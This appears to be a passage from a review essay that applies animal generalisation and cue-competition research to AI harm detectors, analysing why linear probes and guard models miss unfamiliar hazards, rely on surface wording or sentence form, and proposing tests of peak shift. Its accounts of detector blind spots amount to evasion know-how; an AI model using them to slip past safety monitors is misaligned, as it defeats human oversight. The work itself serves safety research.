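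Lee and Livesey tested whether similarity still influences people after they have found a rule. They showed students pictures of nine coloured circles, supposedly by two artists. One artist's circles were slightly bluer and larger, for instance, and the other's were greener and smaller. They told each student to pay attention to either colour or size. In the test, one group could use its rule on every picture. The other group could not use its rule on half of the pictures, because these differed only in the dimension the students had not been told to watch. A student with a rule about colour, for example, saw some pictures that differed only in size.

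Among the pictures where both groups could use their rule, students whose rule always worked became more accurate as the pictures became more extreme. They also rated the most extreme pictures as the least typical of the artist, so they weren't just mistaking them for pictures they had seen. The other group's accuracy on the same pictures was highest just beyond the training pictures and then seemed to decline, although 77 of these 89 students could correctly state how the artists differed.

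The statistical evidence for that decline is weak, as it narrowly missed the significance level Lee and Livesey had set. In an unplanned analysis, they then split the trials and found a clearer rise and fall in accuracy on those that came straight after a picture where the rule was no help. Accuracy rose more steadily when the rule had just worked. They interpret this to mean that people learn both the relation and the physical features, and fall back on the features when they lose confidence in the rule.

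### Rules against similarity

*Role of Cue Training, Context, and Stimulus Intensity on Fear Generalization in Humans* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), a study of threat learning, seems to show the opposite. It used 11 circles from 5 to 12.5 centimetres across. The middle-sized one was the danger signal, and a shock to the wrist followed it 75% of the time. Some participants saw only this circle during training. Others also saw a safe signal, which was the smallest circle for half of them and the largest for the rest. All participants then rated how likely a shock was for each of the 11 circles, and finally chose a description of how they had decided.

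Of the 99 participants, 59 chose a linear rule, in which risk rose or fell steadily with size, and 33 said they had judged by similarity to the danger signal. Among participants trained with a safe signal, the linear group expected a shock most from the largest circle, which Gao and colleagues call a peak shift, while the similarity group expected it most from the danger signal itself. The shift therefore appeared in people who used a rule, whereas Lee and Livesey treat it as a sign that people have stopped using one.

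Much of the conflict arises because the papers define peak shift differently. Lee and Livesey require responses to rise beyond S+ and then fall again. In the linear group trained with a safe signal, ratings were highest at the end of the range, so the data could not show a later fall. Lee and Livesey would call this a steadily rising gradient and take it as evidence of a rule, so the two results agree on this point.

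"Similarity" also has two meanings. Someone who reports judging each circle by its closeness to the danger signal must rate the danger signal highest. In Spence's account, and in later theories that explain learning as links between physical features and outcomes, the response also depends on closeness to S−, which moves the peak. S− can affect a person this way even if they can't report it. The safe signal in this study was also five sizes away from the danger signal and easy to tell from it. Hanson's pigeons shifted least when S− was far from S+, so under these theories we would not expect much of a shift here.

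Averaging across people can also produce a peak shift. In *Peak Shift and Rules in Human Generalization*, Lee, Hayes and Lovibond (2018) trained people with shades between blue and green, using a causal judgment task in one experiment and electric shocks in another. The group gradients had shifted peaks after training with S+ and S−, but not after training with S+ alone. When the researchers grouped people by the rule they reported, the shifted gradient separated into one that peaked at S+ and one that rose in a straight line.

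Suppose half of the participants go by similarity and rate S+ and the next three stimuli on the side away from S− as 9, 8, 5 and 2, while the other half follow a linear rule and rate them 5, 7, 8 and 9. The averages are 7, 7.5, 6.5 and 5.5, so the group's peak is at the first stimulus beyond S+, although no individual rated that stimulus highest. Without an S−, some people would guess that bluer is more dangerous and others that greener is, so their linear trends would cancel out and leave the peak at S+.

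This result weakens human group averages as evidence for Spence's mechanism. It could even apply to Lee and Livesey's unplanned analysis, which still combined many students who may have been doing different things. But it can't explain the shifts Collins found in individual pigeons. Most plausibly, the same curve can arise in two ways. Pigeons, and people without a usable rule, respond to physical features that distinguish S+ from S−, whereas a group of people can show a shifted peak because some of them follow a rule and others don't.

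### Safe examples decide where the peak goes

By either route, the safe or unrewarded signal (S−) determines the direction of the shift. Hanson's pigeons all got food at the same wavelength, and the colour they pecked most depended on which colour had gone unrewarded. In Gao and colleagues' study, the danger signal was the same circle for everyone. Participants whose safe signal was the smallest circle expected a shock most from the largest circle, while those whose safe signal was the largest circle expected it most from the danger signal itself.

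These two outcomes are asymmetric, probably because bigger circles may seem more threatening in themselves. Participants who followed a linear rule but had never seen a safe signal gave their highest ratings to the ninth circle rather than the sixth. The effects of size and the safe signal both favored larger circles when the safe signal was small, but opposed each other when it was large.

The safe examples used to train a harm detector therefore help determine which untrained inputs look most dangerous to it. Caldicott and colleagues make the same point about detection dogs: adding an unrewarded odour to the training moves a dog's strongest response away from that odour, to a smell other than the target. If a classifier's harmful examples are moderately technical requests about explosives and its safe examples are school chemistry questions, technical language helps separate the two sets.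 A classifier that behaved like Hanson's pigeons would give its highest scores to requests more technical than any of the harmful examples, and some of those would be harmless questions from professional chemists. If the safe examples were research-level questions instead, the highest scores would go to less technical requests.

*When time matters* (2026) explains that if two safe signals lie at equal distances on either side of the danger signal, their inhibition cancels out and the peak should not shift. A linear rule also fails, because neither "more" nor "less" predicts danger. The paper cites an experiment on people by Ng and colleagues that used this arrangement and found no peak shift. For the explosives classifier, this would mean including both school questions and research questions among the safe examples. That would balance the examples only for technical language, and the two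 sets might still differ in length, tone or some other respect nobody had thought to balance.

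## Do probes and neural networks respond most strongly to examples they never saw?

A linear probe can give its highest scores to inputs well outside its training data, depending on how the activations change as a hazard becomes more extreme. The score keeps rising if the activations move in a straight line from the safe examples through the harmful ones and beyond. If their path bends, the score can rise and then fall, as the pecking of Hanson's pigeons did.

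### One formula for pigeons and probes

Ghirlanda and Enquist's overlap index, d(s) = s·(s₊ − s₋), has the same form as the score of a mean-difference probe with weights s₊ − s₋. With more than one example of each kind, the probe's score is the input's average overlap with the harmful examples minus its average overlap with the safe ones. This match was derived mathematically, not found by experiment, and it is exact only for mean-difference probes, because logistic regression can learn different weights.

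Suppose a probe reads three activations. Its safe example is (1, 0, 0) and its harmful example is (2, 1, 0), so the weights are (1, 1, 0). The safe example scores 1, the harmful one scores 3, and the operator sets the threshold halfway between them, at 2.

The input (3, 2, 0) lies one step further in the same direction and scores 5. The probe never saw it in training, yet rates it well above the harmful example it did see. Nothing can be closer to the harmful example than that example itself, so closeness can't explain the higher score. The explanation is that overlap also depends on the size of the activations. Ghirlanda and Enquist give the relation

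a·b = ½(‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − distance²)

where ‖a‖ is the length of a as a vector, which they interpret as the stimulus's intensity. The overlap between (3, 2, 0) and the harmful example is ½(13 + 5 − 2) = 8, while the harmful example's overlap with itself is only 5.

Suppose a new hazard produces the activations (0, 0, 5). Both training examples had a zero in the third position, so the probe gives that activation no weight, and the hazard scores 0. It would still score 0 if the activation were 50. This is lower than the safe example's score, so the hazard passes. Any threshold low enough to catch it would also flag the safe example.

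Real probes have thousands of weights, and few of them are exactly zero, so a new kind of hazard will usually move the score a little. The score could go up or down, because training didn't tie those weights to that hazard.

### Why some gradients keep rising and others have a peak

Ghirlanda and Enquist describe the straight line through the two training stimuli as

s(x) = x·s₊ + (1 − x)·s₋

so x = 0 gives S−, x = 1 gives S+, and larger values lie beyond S+. In the example above, the score along this line is 1 + 2x. In general it rises by ‖s₊ − s₋‖² for each unit of x, which is positive whenever the two stimuli differ. The response should therefore keep rising past S+ for as long as the stimuli stay on the line.

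Loudness comes close to this case, because a louder noise excites the same receptors more. But total intensity doesn't have to increase for the response to grow stronger. Ghirlanda and Enquist propose an experiment with two white lights. For S+, the left light is dim and the right one is bright, and for S− they are swapped, so both stimuli give off the same amount of light. The model still predicts that if the left light becomes even dimmer and the right one even brighter, an animal will respond more strongly than it does to S+.

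The nearest evidence Ghirlanda and Enquist cite comes from ringed plovers. In 1937, Koehler and Zagarus found that these birds preferred artificial eggs with black speckles on white to normal eggs, which are dark brown on light brown. If the sandy ground around the nest acts as S− (the stimulus an animal learns not to respond to), the artificial eggs differ from it in the same way as real eggs, but to a greater degree. Koehler and Zagarus didn't test other patterns, so Ghirlanda and Enquist call their own interpretation provisional.

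As wavelength increases, by contrast, each receptor's activity rises and then falls while other receptors become more active, so the path through the space of receptor activity bends. If there are many evenly spaced receptors with bell-shaped sensitivity, the overlap between two colours is also a bell curve, falling as the difference in wavelength grows. d(s) is then one bell curve minus another, which is Spence's subtraction with excitation and inhibition of equal strength.

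With S+ at 550 nanometres and curves as wide as in the earlier example of Spence's theory, the peak falls at about 537 when S− is at 555, 540 when it is at 560, 544 when it is at 570, and 549 when it is at 590. This order matches Hanson's results, and here it doesn't depend on an assumption about how much inhibition each S− needs.

The model also explains why, after training with a tone (S+) and silence, responses peak at S+ rather than at a shifted tone. Silence overlaps equally little with every tone, so differences in response depend only on overlap with S+. If all the test tones are equally intense, none can overlap with S+ more than S+ does with itself.

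A probe's scores could either keep rising or reach a maximum, depending on where it reads the model's activations. Many language models rescale their activations to a standard length between layers, and a probe that reads them after this step can't give ever-rising scores. Activations that point exactly along s₊ − s₋ then get the highest possible score. The harmful example's activations point in a different direction, so the maximum lies beyond them. Whether any real text produces such activations would have to be measured.

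A difficulty with the animal model suggests that the choice of layer may also matter. Ghirlanda and Enquist note that animals trained on a tilted line show ordinary generalization gradients when tested on other angles, even though lines at different angles overlap only in a small area near their centre. Receptor activity alone can't explain this, so the relevant similarity must arise at a later stage of processing. In a language model too, the representations of a series of requests might follow a nearly straight path at one layer and a bent one at another.

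### Networks trained on the animals' tasks

Networks with several layers can learn nonlinear relations between input and output, so the formula for a linear probe can't predict their responses. In 1993, the zoologists Magnus Enquist and Anthony Arak used a small network to model how female birds recognise males. India Environment Portal's *Turning on the sexually fastidious female* describes the set-up. The input represented a male with a certain tail length, and the strength of the output represented the female's response. Enquist and Arak trained the network with a procedure that mimics natural selection until it responded strongly to long tails and weakly to short ones.

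Models of this kind led to the claim that any recognition system will have hidden preferences for signals it has never encountered, and that these preferences explain extravagant ornaments. Dawkins and Guilford (1995), in *An exaggerated preference for simple neural network models of signal evolution?*, objected that the networks' responses to exaggerated signals may not closely parallel peak shift. They thought one-dimensional models with a handful of units were too unlike real animals' recognition systems to support general claims about perception, though they accepted that more sophisticated networks capture known properties of vision.

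The overlap model gives a reason to take this objection seriously. If a larger input represents a longer tail, the stimuli lie on a straight line, and we should expect the response to keep rising. Such a response is weak evidence about gradients that rise and then fall. The 2019 review *Endless forms of sexual selection* also distinguishes peak shift from open-ended gradients.

Several researchers, including Arak and Enquist, added to the debate in 1995. *Hidden preferences*, which replicates and extends one of Arak and Enquist's simulations of symmetrical signals, criticizes the debate for having paid only cursory attention to method.

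Comparing networks with animals experiment by experiment tests the parallel better. In *Artificial neural networks as models of stimulus control*, Ghirlanda and Enquist (1998) trained multilayer networks on the same tasks that animals had learned, then tested how the networks generalized. The networks reproduced peak shift and the effects of stimulus intensity.

*How training and testing histories affect generalization* (2007) reports that a simple network also reproduced how peak shift depends on the training and testing procedure. One such procedure was errorless learning, in which the trainer introduces S− so gradually that the animal hardly ever responds to it. The network had been developed to account for other phenomena, so it is less likely to have been tuned to give these results. Together the two papers answer much of the objection about peak shift, but they don't show that a classifier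 trained on thousands of varied texts would behave the same way.

### Image networks

*Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli* (2019) searched for the images that most strongly activate single units of CaffeNet, a trained image-recognition network. In an example run, a program generated 20 images, used the unit's responses to produce the next 20, and continued for 500 rounds. The paper calls an image a super stimulus if it activates the unit more than any picture in ImageNet, a standard collection of training images.

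*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) reports a similar effect in a model that predicts human brain activity. An image optimised for the brain's face area produced a predicted response about four times as strong as the response to a photograph of a face. According to the paper, the stronger response doesn't mean that the model treats the image as a face in any everyday sense.

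So the strongest response can lie far from natural examples. But neither study changed the S− and checked whether the peak moved away from it, as the definition of peak shift requires.

Rustom, Öğmen and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Object Detection, Recognition, Deep Learning, and the Universal Law of Generalization*, looked for something like Shepard's gradient in an image network. They trained versions of AlexNet on photographs of 15 kinds of animal, some clearly visible and some camouflaged. They compressed the last layer's 15 outputs, one for each kind, into a three-dimensional map. They then examined how the "frog" output, for example, changes with distance from the centre of the frog pictures on the map.

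As distance from the average position increased, the output fell for some pictures and rose for others. The researchers then searched the map for another point, the "true center," from which the output would fall steadily. The decline from that point was nearly linear, unlike the exponential or bell-shaped gradients found in animals. Camouflaged pictures lay on the same line as clear ones, mostly near the bottom.

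This is weak evidence for a law of generalization in networks, because the search selected each centre for its declining curve. The straight line may also come from the method. The map is built from the outputs, so the "frog" output is likely to change roughly linearly across it. Such an output rises in one direction from the middle of the cluster and falls in the other, which would produce the two branches. It falls in nearly a straight line from a point at the high end.

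The split is probably more informative than the straight line. It means some pictures further from the average frog produced a stronger "frog" output than pictures closer to it. A linear probe behaves the same way when an input moves beyond the average harmful example.

### Inputs far from the training data

Most of these examples involve inputs just beyond the training data. Two results about inputs much further away seem to conflict. Matthias Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that some common networks become increasingly confident far from their training data. Kang and colleagues found in 2023 that networks often drift towards a constant answer instead.

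Hein's result concerns networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. As an input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, the set of units that are switched on eventually stops changing, and from then on the network is a linear function along that direction. If the score for "harmful" then exceeds the score for "safe" by half the multiplier, the usual conversion of scores to probabilities gives "harmful" a probability of 0.73 at a multiplier of 2, 0.993 at 10 and 0.99995 at 20.

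Confidence rises in this way unless the leading scores grow at exactly the same rate. The network could equally become certain that the input is safe, so high confidence far from the training data does not show that an input is dangerous. The proof also requires an input that can grow without limit. One can in principle multiply an image's brightness values by 20, but sentences have no corresponding operation.

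Kang and colleagues studied more natural changes, such as corrupted images. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) recount in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* that the networks reverted to the optimal constant solution. This is the single answer that gives the lowest average error if the network must ignore its input. For squared error, it is the average label. If 300 of a detector's 1,000 training texts are harmful, with harmful coded as 1 and safe as 0, the constant is 0.3. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 would miss every unfamiliar hazard if it reverted to 0.3 on them.

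Kang and colleagues argue that the drift occurs because unfamiliar inputs tend to activate the network's learned features less, so the constants added at each layer dominate the output. Similarly, in a linear probe, w·x shrinks towards zero and leaves only the constant b.

The two results are compatible because they describe different ways of leaving the training data. In the three-activation example, moving from (2, 1, 0) to (20, 10, 0) raises the score from 3 to 30. Moving to (0, 0, 5) lowers it to 0, as would moving to any other value in the third position with the first two at 0. A detector's response therefore depends on whether the move strengthens or weakens the features it uses, not only on the distance from the training data.

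Rubruck and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, simple linear networks with added constants learn the constant answer before they learn to tell inputs apart. They observed the same order in image networks, and saw signs of it in people who learned a category task over three days. If training stops too soon, a detector's output may therefore mostly reflect how common harm was in its training data. This early effect differs from drifting back to the constant answer on unfamiliar inputs, because in their linear networks the pull towards the average answer is strongest for inputs that resemble the average input.

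### The missing test on language models

No published experiment appears to have tested a language-model probe or guard model for peak shift. Some researchers already use a detector's score to measure how harmful a request is. *Reactivating Alignment* (2026), for example, describes a defence that uses a mean-difference probe and calls its output a harmfulness score. The probe separates harmful from harmless requests well, but this doesn't establish that a higher score means a more harmful request.

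The score could partly reflect something else, such as the model's tendency to refuse. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) builds one mean-difference direction for harm and another for refusal, and measures scores in standard deviations of ordinary harmless traffic. Requests the model answered scored about 2.5 to 3.1 on the refusal direction, and those it refused scored 6.3 to 8.3. Scores on the harm direction followed a similar pattern. A request with a very high score might therefore be one the model readily recognises as something to refuse, and not necessarily the most dangerous one.

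Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing severity in *FlexGuard*. They collected 2,000 prompts and 2,000 responses, each labeled with one of five tiers from benign to extreme. Human annotators checked and corrected the labels. The researchers then tested guard models with three definitions of "unsafe". The strict one covered everything above benign, and the loose one covered only the top two tiers. For each model that gave a continuous score, they set a separate threshold for each definition.

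On prompts, the guard model Qwen3Guard had an F1 score of 83.0 under the strict definition of harm and 67.1 under the loose one. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct. Ding and colleagues take the drop as a sign that guard models adapt poorly to changes in the definition of harm.

Part of the drop has a simpler explanation, which is that F1 tends to fall when unsafe items become rarer. Half of the test items are unsafe under the strict definition, but only a quarter are under the loose one. If a detector catches 80% of unsafe items and wrongly flags 15% of safe ones, this change alone would lower its F1 from 82 to 71.

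Comparisons under the same definition avoid this problem. FlexGuard, which Ding and colleagues trained to give severity scores, reached 78.3 on the loose definition, against Qwen3Guard's 67.1. The same base model averaged 64.3 across the three definitions when they trained it only on safe and unsafe labels, and 77.9 when they trained it on adjusted severity scores. So detectors trained only to separate safe from unsafe don't necessarily learn to rank harms by severity. But the training data weren't limited to one level of severity, so these results can't show how a detector treats harms more extreme than any it was trained on.

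A test of peak shift needs requests that differ in severity and as little else as possible. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) built a five-level ladder of such requests. One example goes from help with a monthly budget, through hiding business income from the tax authority, to laundering the proceeds of an illegal sale. On this ladder, the refusal rate of the language model OLMo-3 never exceeded about 17% and didn't rise steadily with severity. Nobody seems to have trained a probe on one level of such a ladder and tested it on the others.

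Suppose researchers wrote ladders with seven levels on many topics, and had people rate their severity without seeing any detector's scores. Every probe would learn from the same harmful examples at level 4. Only the safe examples would change, much as Hanson changed only the unrewarded colour. In one condition, the researchers would deliberately reverse the usual order and label level 5 "safe", to check that the peak moves away from S− and not simply towards more severe requests. The possible explanations predict different gradients:

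| How the score works | "Safe" examples at level 3 | "Safe" examples at level 1 | "Safe" examples at level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations follow a straight path | Rises up to level 7 | Rises up to level 7 | Rises down to level 1 |
| Activations follow a bent path, as with wavelength | Peaks above level 4, then falls | Peaks closer to level 4 | Peaks below level 4 |
| Only closeness to the harmful examples matters | Peaks at level 4 | Peaks at level 4 | Peaks at level 4 |

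The researchers should compare raw scores rather than probabilities. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so several levels might all come out at 0.99, which would hide a peak just as the floor effect hides the lowest point of a pigeon's gradient. They should also plot each topic separately, because averaging could create a shifted peak that no single topic shows, as it did with groups of people.

Researchers could also check the explanation directly by measuring whether the activations change in the same direction from level 4 to level 5 as from level 3 to level 4. If the direction shifts enough as severity increases, the score at level 7 could fall below the threshold, and a detector trained on moderately severe requests would miss the most severe ones.

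## Which features of the dangerous examples does a detector learn?

Dangerous examples usually have several features, and a detector could learn to respond to any of them. A rat that gets a shock while a light is on and a noise is playing might learn to fear the light, the noise or both. A probe trained on harmful requests might learn to respond to the harm, certain words or the way the sentences begin.

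How much an animal learns about one of these features depends on how well the others already predict the danger. Psychologists call this cue competition, and the equation they use to explain it also describes learning in many linear classifiers.

### Kamin's rats

Kamin (1967), in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, trained hungry rats to press a bar for food. Sometimes a three-minute signal came on and ended with a brief shock. Frightened rats stop pressing, so he measured fear as the ratio of presses during the signal to total presses during the signal and the three minutes before it. A ratio of 0.50 means that the signal made no difference, and 0 means that the rat stopped pressing during the signal.

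One group of rats had eight trials in which a light and a noise came on together before the shock. When the light later came on alone, their ratio was 0.05, so they had learned to fear it. A second group had the same eight trials after 16 trials in which only the noise came before the shock. Their ratio for the light was 0.45, close to the 0.44 of rats that had never seen the light before a shock. The second group had therefore learned almost nothing about the light, an effect known as blocking.

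These rats had noticed the light. When it first accompanied the noise, most pressed the bar slightly more than before. Blocking nearly disappeared, with a ratio of 0.14, if the shock became four times as strong when the light first appeared. Rats that got the strong shock from the beginning still showed blocking, so strength alone wasn't the reason. Kamin suggested that an animal learns about a signal only when the shock surprises it. For the blocked rats, the noise had already made the shock predictable.

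Signals can compete without any earlier training. Kamin shocked other rats after presenting a light and a faint noise together. The ratio was 0.03 for the light but 0.42 for the noise. This effect, in which a strong signal prevents learning about a weak one that accompanies it, is called overshadowing. When the noise was louder, rats learned to fear both signals.

*The fate of redundant cues* (Jones and Pearce, 2014) describes another kind of competition, which Wagner and colleagues found in 1968. They always presented rats with a signal, X, together with one of two others, A or B, and the outcome followed half of the time. For one group, the outcome always followed A and never followed B, while for the other it followed each of them half of the time. X influenced the first group less, although it predicted the outcome equally well for both. Psychologists call this the relative-validity effect.

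### An equation for surprise

In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned the idea of surprise into an equation:

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

V is the strength of the association between one signal and the shock, and ΔV is how much it changes in one trial. α depends on how noticeable the signal is, and β is a learning rate. λ is the greatest strength that the shock can support, or zero if no shock comes. ΣV is the total strength of the signals present, so λ − ΣV measures how surprising the outcome is. Gluck (2007) explains that a completely unexpected shock should cause a lot of learning, and a partly expected shock should cause less.

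Suppose that αβ is 0.2 for both signals and λ is 1. The first trial with the noise raises its strength from 0 to 0.2, and the second adds 0.2 × 0.8, for a total of 0.36. After 16 trials, its strength is 0.97. When the light joins the noise, the surprise is only 0.03, so the light gains about 0.006 on its first trial and about 0.01 over eight. If the rats had no earlier trials with the noise, the surprise would start at 1, and the light would reach 0.49 after eight trials.

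In Kamin, *"Attention-like" Processes in Classical Conditioning*, a further group had four trials with the noise before the light joined it. The calculated strengths put the three groups in the same order as the measured ratios:

| Trials with the noise alone | Calculated strength of the light | Measured ratio for the light (lower means more fear) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
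| 16 | 0.01 | 0.45 |

A stronger shock has a larger λ. If λ rises to 2 when the light first appears, the surprise jumps from 0.03 to 1.03, and the light's strength ends up at about 0.5 despite the earlier training. The equation also explains overshadowing, because a faint noise has a small α and gains only a small share of the total strength before the surprise falls to near zero.

The Rescorla-Wagner equation explains relative validity only if the learning rate β is larger when the outcome occurs than when it doesn't, which Rescorla and Wagner generally assumed. If β is the same in both cases and all the signals are equally noticeable, the equation predicts that X will reach a strength of 0.33 in both of Wagner's groups.

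### The same equation in a classifier

Gluck and Bower (1988), in *From Conditioning to Category Learning*, point out that this equation is essentially identical to a rule that Widrow and Hoff proposed in 1960 for training simple networks. For a linear probe without a constant, the rule is

Δwᵢ = β(y − w·x)xᵢ

where y is the label (1 for harmful and 0 for safe), xᵢ is one activation and wᵢ is its weight. The score w·x corresponds to ΣV, and the label corresponds to λ. If each xᵢ is 1 when a signal is present and 0 when it is absent, the two equations are the same except for α. The standard update for logistic regression also has this form, with the score first converted to a probability.

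Kamin's rats learned about the noise first and the light later, whereas a classifier usually goes through its examples many times in mixed order. Signals can still compete when the order is mixed. Gluck and Bower note that the equation also predicts little learning about the added signal when trials with one signal are mixed among trials with both. *An exploration of error-driven learning in simple two-layer networks* (Hoppe, Hendriks and colleagues, 2022) describes the general result that the rule changes each input's influence according to how informative that input is about the outcome.

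The rule also correctly predicted some human judgments. Gluck and Bower asked students to diagnose 250 imaginary patients from four symptoms, with feedback after each diagnosis. One of the two possible diseases was much rarer than the other. As the rule predicted, students overestimated how strongly the most telling symptom pointed to the rare disease.

The equation is less successful with animals than the table suggests. Jones and Pearce trained rats with two kinds of redundant signal. Sugar water always followed one kind, the blocked signal, and followed the other half of the time. The equation predicts a weaker response to the blocked signal, but over two tests the rats responded to it more strongly.

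Even blocking is hard to reproduce. In *The Elusive Nature of the Blocking Effect*, Maes, Boddez and colleagues (2016) report 15 experiments that failed to find it. Soto argues in *Contemporary associative learning theory predicts failures to obtain blocking* that newer theories predict such failures, especially when both signals involve the same sense. The original team replied in *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative* that both signals involved the same sense in ten of the 15 experiments.

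This dispute matters less for probes, because a programmer chooses the learning rule rather than inferring it from behaviour. But the match between the equations doesn't guarantee identical results. In *Connectionism and Classical Conditioning*, Dawson shows that a simple network and the Rescorla-Wagner model can make different predictions about conditioning experiments despite being formally equivalent, which he attributes to differences in their algorithms.

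### When only questions are harmful

Suppose every harmful training example is a question and every safe one is an instruction. A probe could then fit the labels equally well by detecting harm or by detecting sentence form.

A hypothetical probe uses just two activations. The first is 3 for a question and 0 for an instruction, and the second is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. The training examples are harmful questions, (3, 1), and harmless instructions, (0, 0). If both weights start at zero, Widrow and Hoff's rule leads to weights of (0.3, 0.1), because the larger activation changes its weight faster. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe classifies all the training examples correctly. But it relies more on sentence form than on harm, so it flags a harmless question, which scores 0.9, and passes a harmful instruction, which scores only 0.1.

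Adding harmless questions to the training data solves the problem. These questions have activations (3, 0) and should score 0, so the only weights that fit all the examples are (0, 1), which make the probe respond only to harm.

A mean-difference probe would still fail if half of the safe examples were questions. The average safe activations would be (1.5, 0), and subtracting them from the harmful average of (3, 1) gives weights of (1.5, 1). A harmful question then scores 5.5, a harmless question 4.5 and a harmful instruction 1. A threshold halfway between the average harmful and safe scores is about 3.9, so the probe flags the harmless question and misses the harmful instruction. The probe's formula doesn't use prediction error, so a feature keeps its weight even when another feature predicts the labels better.

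### Probes that missed almost everything

Real probes can fail in a similar way. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on last-layer activations from several language models. Each training set combined a published collection of harmful requests with a collection of harmless ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on other requests from the same collections.

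They then tested probes on unfamiliar collections. One probe for the model Gemma-3-27b was trained on the harmful requests in ForbiddenQuestions and the harmless ones in Alpaca. It classified 99.4% of familiar data correctly, but detected 0.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 1.2% of those in AdvBench. Probes trained on the harmful collection BeaverTailsEval did better, but detected at most 43% of the requests in either set.

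Wang and colleagues conclude that probes learn superficial patterns rather than the meaning of harm. They kept this conclusion when they published the paper in *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in July 2026.

Part of their evidence comes from much simpler classifiers that only counted words or short sequences of words. These classifiers were 84% to 100% accurate on familiar data, mostly above 95%, so a classifier could do well on that data without understanding the requests. This doesn't show that the probes also relied on words, since two classifiers can give the same answers for different reasons.

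A second experiment tested more directly what the probes responded to. GPT-4o rewrote harmful requests, replacing the harmful content with something harmless but keeping the sentence structure. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes wrongly flagged 63% to 92% of these rewrites as harmful, depending on the model and training data.

GPT-4o then paraphrased its harmless rewrites to change their sentence structure. For Llama-3.1-8B and requests from AdvBench, the false-alarm rate fell from 79% to 4%. The probes had evidently learned to respond to some feature of the wording that the rewrites kept and the paraphrases removed.

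### Were the probes detecting questions?

The training data may explain why the probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions missed nearly all the harmful requests in HarmBench. The name ForbiddenQuestions suggests that the set consists of questions, while Wang and colleagues describe Alpaca as a collection of instructions. The probe may therefore have learned to flag questions. AdvBench also seems to consist largely of instructions; an example in Fomin (2026), *When Benchmarks Lie*, begins "Suggest methods for". If HarmBench is similar, few of its harmful requests would be questions.

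This is an inference from names and examples, since nobody has published a count of the questions in each collection. It can still be tested against the results, because a probe that responds to questions should raise false alarms on harmless questions and miss harmful instructions. Dolly, the harmless test set, contains at least some questions, such as one about the difference between hardwood and softwood.

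The results fit this prediction. The Gemma-3-27b probe flagged about 10% of the harmless requests in Dolly and none of the harmful ones in HarmBench. Wang and colleagues trained probes on ForbiddenQuestions for seven models, and for six of them the detection rate on HarmBench was lower than the false-alarm rate on Dolly. If the probes had learned to detect harm, but only weakly, they should still have flagged harmful requests more often than harmless ones. Some feature that was more common in the harmful training examples must have been more common in the harmless test requests. Sentence form is a good candidate, though length or punctuation could have the same effect.

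Sentence form can't explain all of the results on harmless rewrites. Some of those probes learned to separate AdvBench from Alpaca, and both datasets seem to contain mainly instructions. These probes still flagged about three-quarters or more of the harmless rewrites. They may have responded to narrower wording patterns, such as the verbs that tend to begin AdvBench's requests.

The rewriting method may also have contributed. The researchers told GPT-4o to choose harmless words that sounded or looked like the harmful ones, and gave "lauder clothes" as a replacement for "launder money". A language model might treat "lauder" as a misspelling of "launder", so traces of the harmful meaning may have remained. The later paraphrases could have removed these traces along with the old sentence structure.

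The probes' scores, and their detection rate on harmful requests paraphrased the same way, would help separate these explanations. The scores matter because a probe could flag a rewrite and still score it well below the harmful original. The detection rate matters because the published paraphrases cover only the harmless rewrites, so the false-alarm rate could have fallen either because the probes correctly classified the requests as harmless or because they no longer flagged anything in the new wording.

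### Is the harm missing from the activations?

A probe can fail to use information about harm even if the activations contain it. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether requests were harmful, the models answered correctly for at least 96.5% of the harmful requests and 99.8% of the harmless ones.

This doesn't prove that the information was available to the probes. Asking a model to judge a request may make it compute something it wouldn't compute when only reading the request. The information could also be present in a form that a linear probe can't use.

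Wang and colleagues plotted the activations along the directions in which they varied most. Harmful requests and their harmless rewrites formed similar clusters. But activations have thousands of directions, and a smaller difference between harmful and harmless requests could lie along one the plot left out.

The researchers also tried different layers, different kinds of classifier, and models that had not been trained to follow instructions. Accuracy on unfamiliar or rewritten data remained low, and they describe the problem as inherent to probing. But none of these comparisons removed the superficial differences between the harmful and harmless training sets. If sentence form predicts every label, a logistic regression and a small neural network should learn to use it equally easily.

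Fomin trained probes on a much wider range of data, and the results suggest that the training set was a large part of the problem. Both papers tested Llama-3.1-8B at its last layer. Fomin's probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench requests when AdvBench was left out of training. The probe that Wang and colleagues trained on ForbiddenQuestions caught 15.2% of them, and the one trained on BeaverTailsEval caught 41.7%. When Dolly was left out instead, Fomin's probe had a false alarm rate of 0.4% on it, compared with 5.8% and 14.0% for the other two probes.

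Much of the improvement on AdvBench may have come from HarmBench, a similar collection that remained in the training data. When Fomin removed both, the detection rate on the two collections together fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. So the activations contain something that helps identify unfamiliar harmful requests, but it falls well short of a general concept of harm.

A more direct test would use equal numbers of harmful questions, harmless questions, harmful instructions and harmless instructions, so that sentence form would not predict harm. If the probe still failed on new collections, that would be much better evidence that the activations lack a usable representation of harm, although researchers would also have to rule out other shortcuts.

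### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 inputs in total. Some datasets had harmful requests, and others had attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, extract hidden information or plant instructions in emails and other material that the model processes. The harmless datasets included ordinary questions and business emails.

In ordinary cross-validation, an experimenter randomly splits all the data into parts, trains on all but one and tests on the one left out. The test inputs are new, but the training data includes other inputs from the same datasets. In a held-out-dataset test, the experimenter leaves an entire dataset out of training and tests only on it. Fomin repeated this for each dataset, after merging two that were almost identical in design.

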